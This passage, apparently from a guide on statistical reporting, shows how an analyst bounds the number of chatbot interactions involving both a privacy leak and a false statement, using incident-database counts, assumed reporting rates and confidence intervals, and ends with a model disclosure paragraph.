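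Qualitative arguments are most useful for narrowing a numerical range. If there is good reason to think that questions about living people cause both leaks and false statements, and no reason to think that one failure prevents the other, an analyst could rule out a negative association. In the running example, this would raise the lower bound on the joint rate from 0 to 0.02% and leave the upper bound at 1%. Readers who reject the argument can use the wider range.

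### A model statement

Suppose the company in the running example has disclosed that its chatbot handled 100,000 interactions in a year, with 1,000 leaks and 2,000 false statements. An outside analyst finds two interactions with both failures in an incident database and assumes that the database captures between 5% and 20% of such interactions. The estimated total is then between 10 and 40. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so allowing for chance widens the range to between 1 and 144.

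That is more than a hundredfold, so the analyst shouldn't present any single number as firmly established. But the upper limit is far below the 1,000 that the separate rates allow, and readers should know this. The analyst could write:

> This estimate covers all 100,000 interactions that the chatbot handled during the year, counting each prompt and its reply as one interaction. A public database that relies mainly on news reports contains two interactions with both a leak and a false statement. If 10% of such interactions reached the database, about 20 occurred, which is also the number we would expect by chance alone. If between 5% and 20% reached it, the number is between 10 and 40, or between 1 and 144 after allowing for random variation in so small a count. These reporting rates are our judgement, and nobody has measured them. We can't tell from these data whether the two failures are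 associated, but the data suggest that no more than about 14% of leaks came with a false statement, unless fewer than 5% of the interactions with both failures reached the database.
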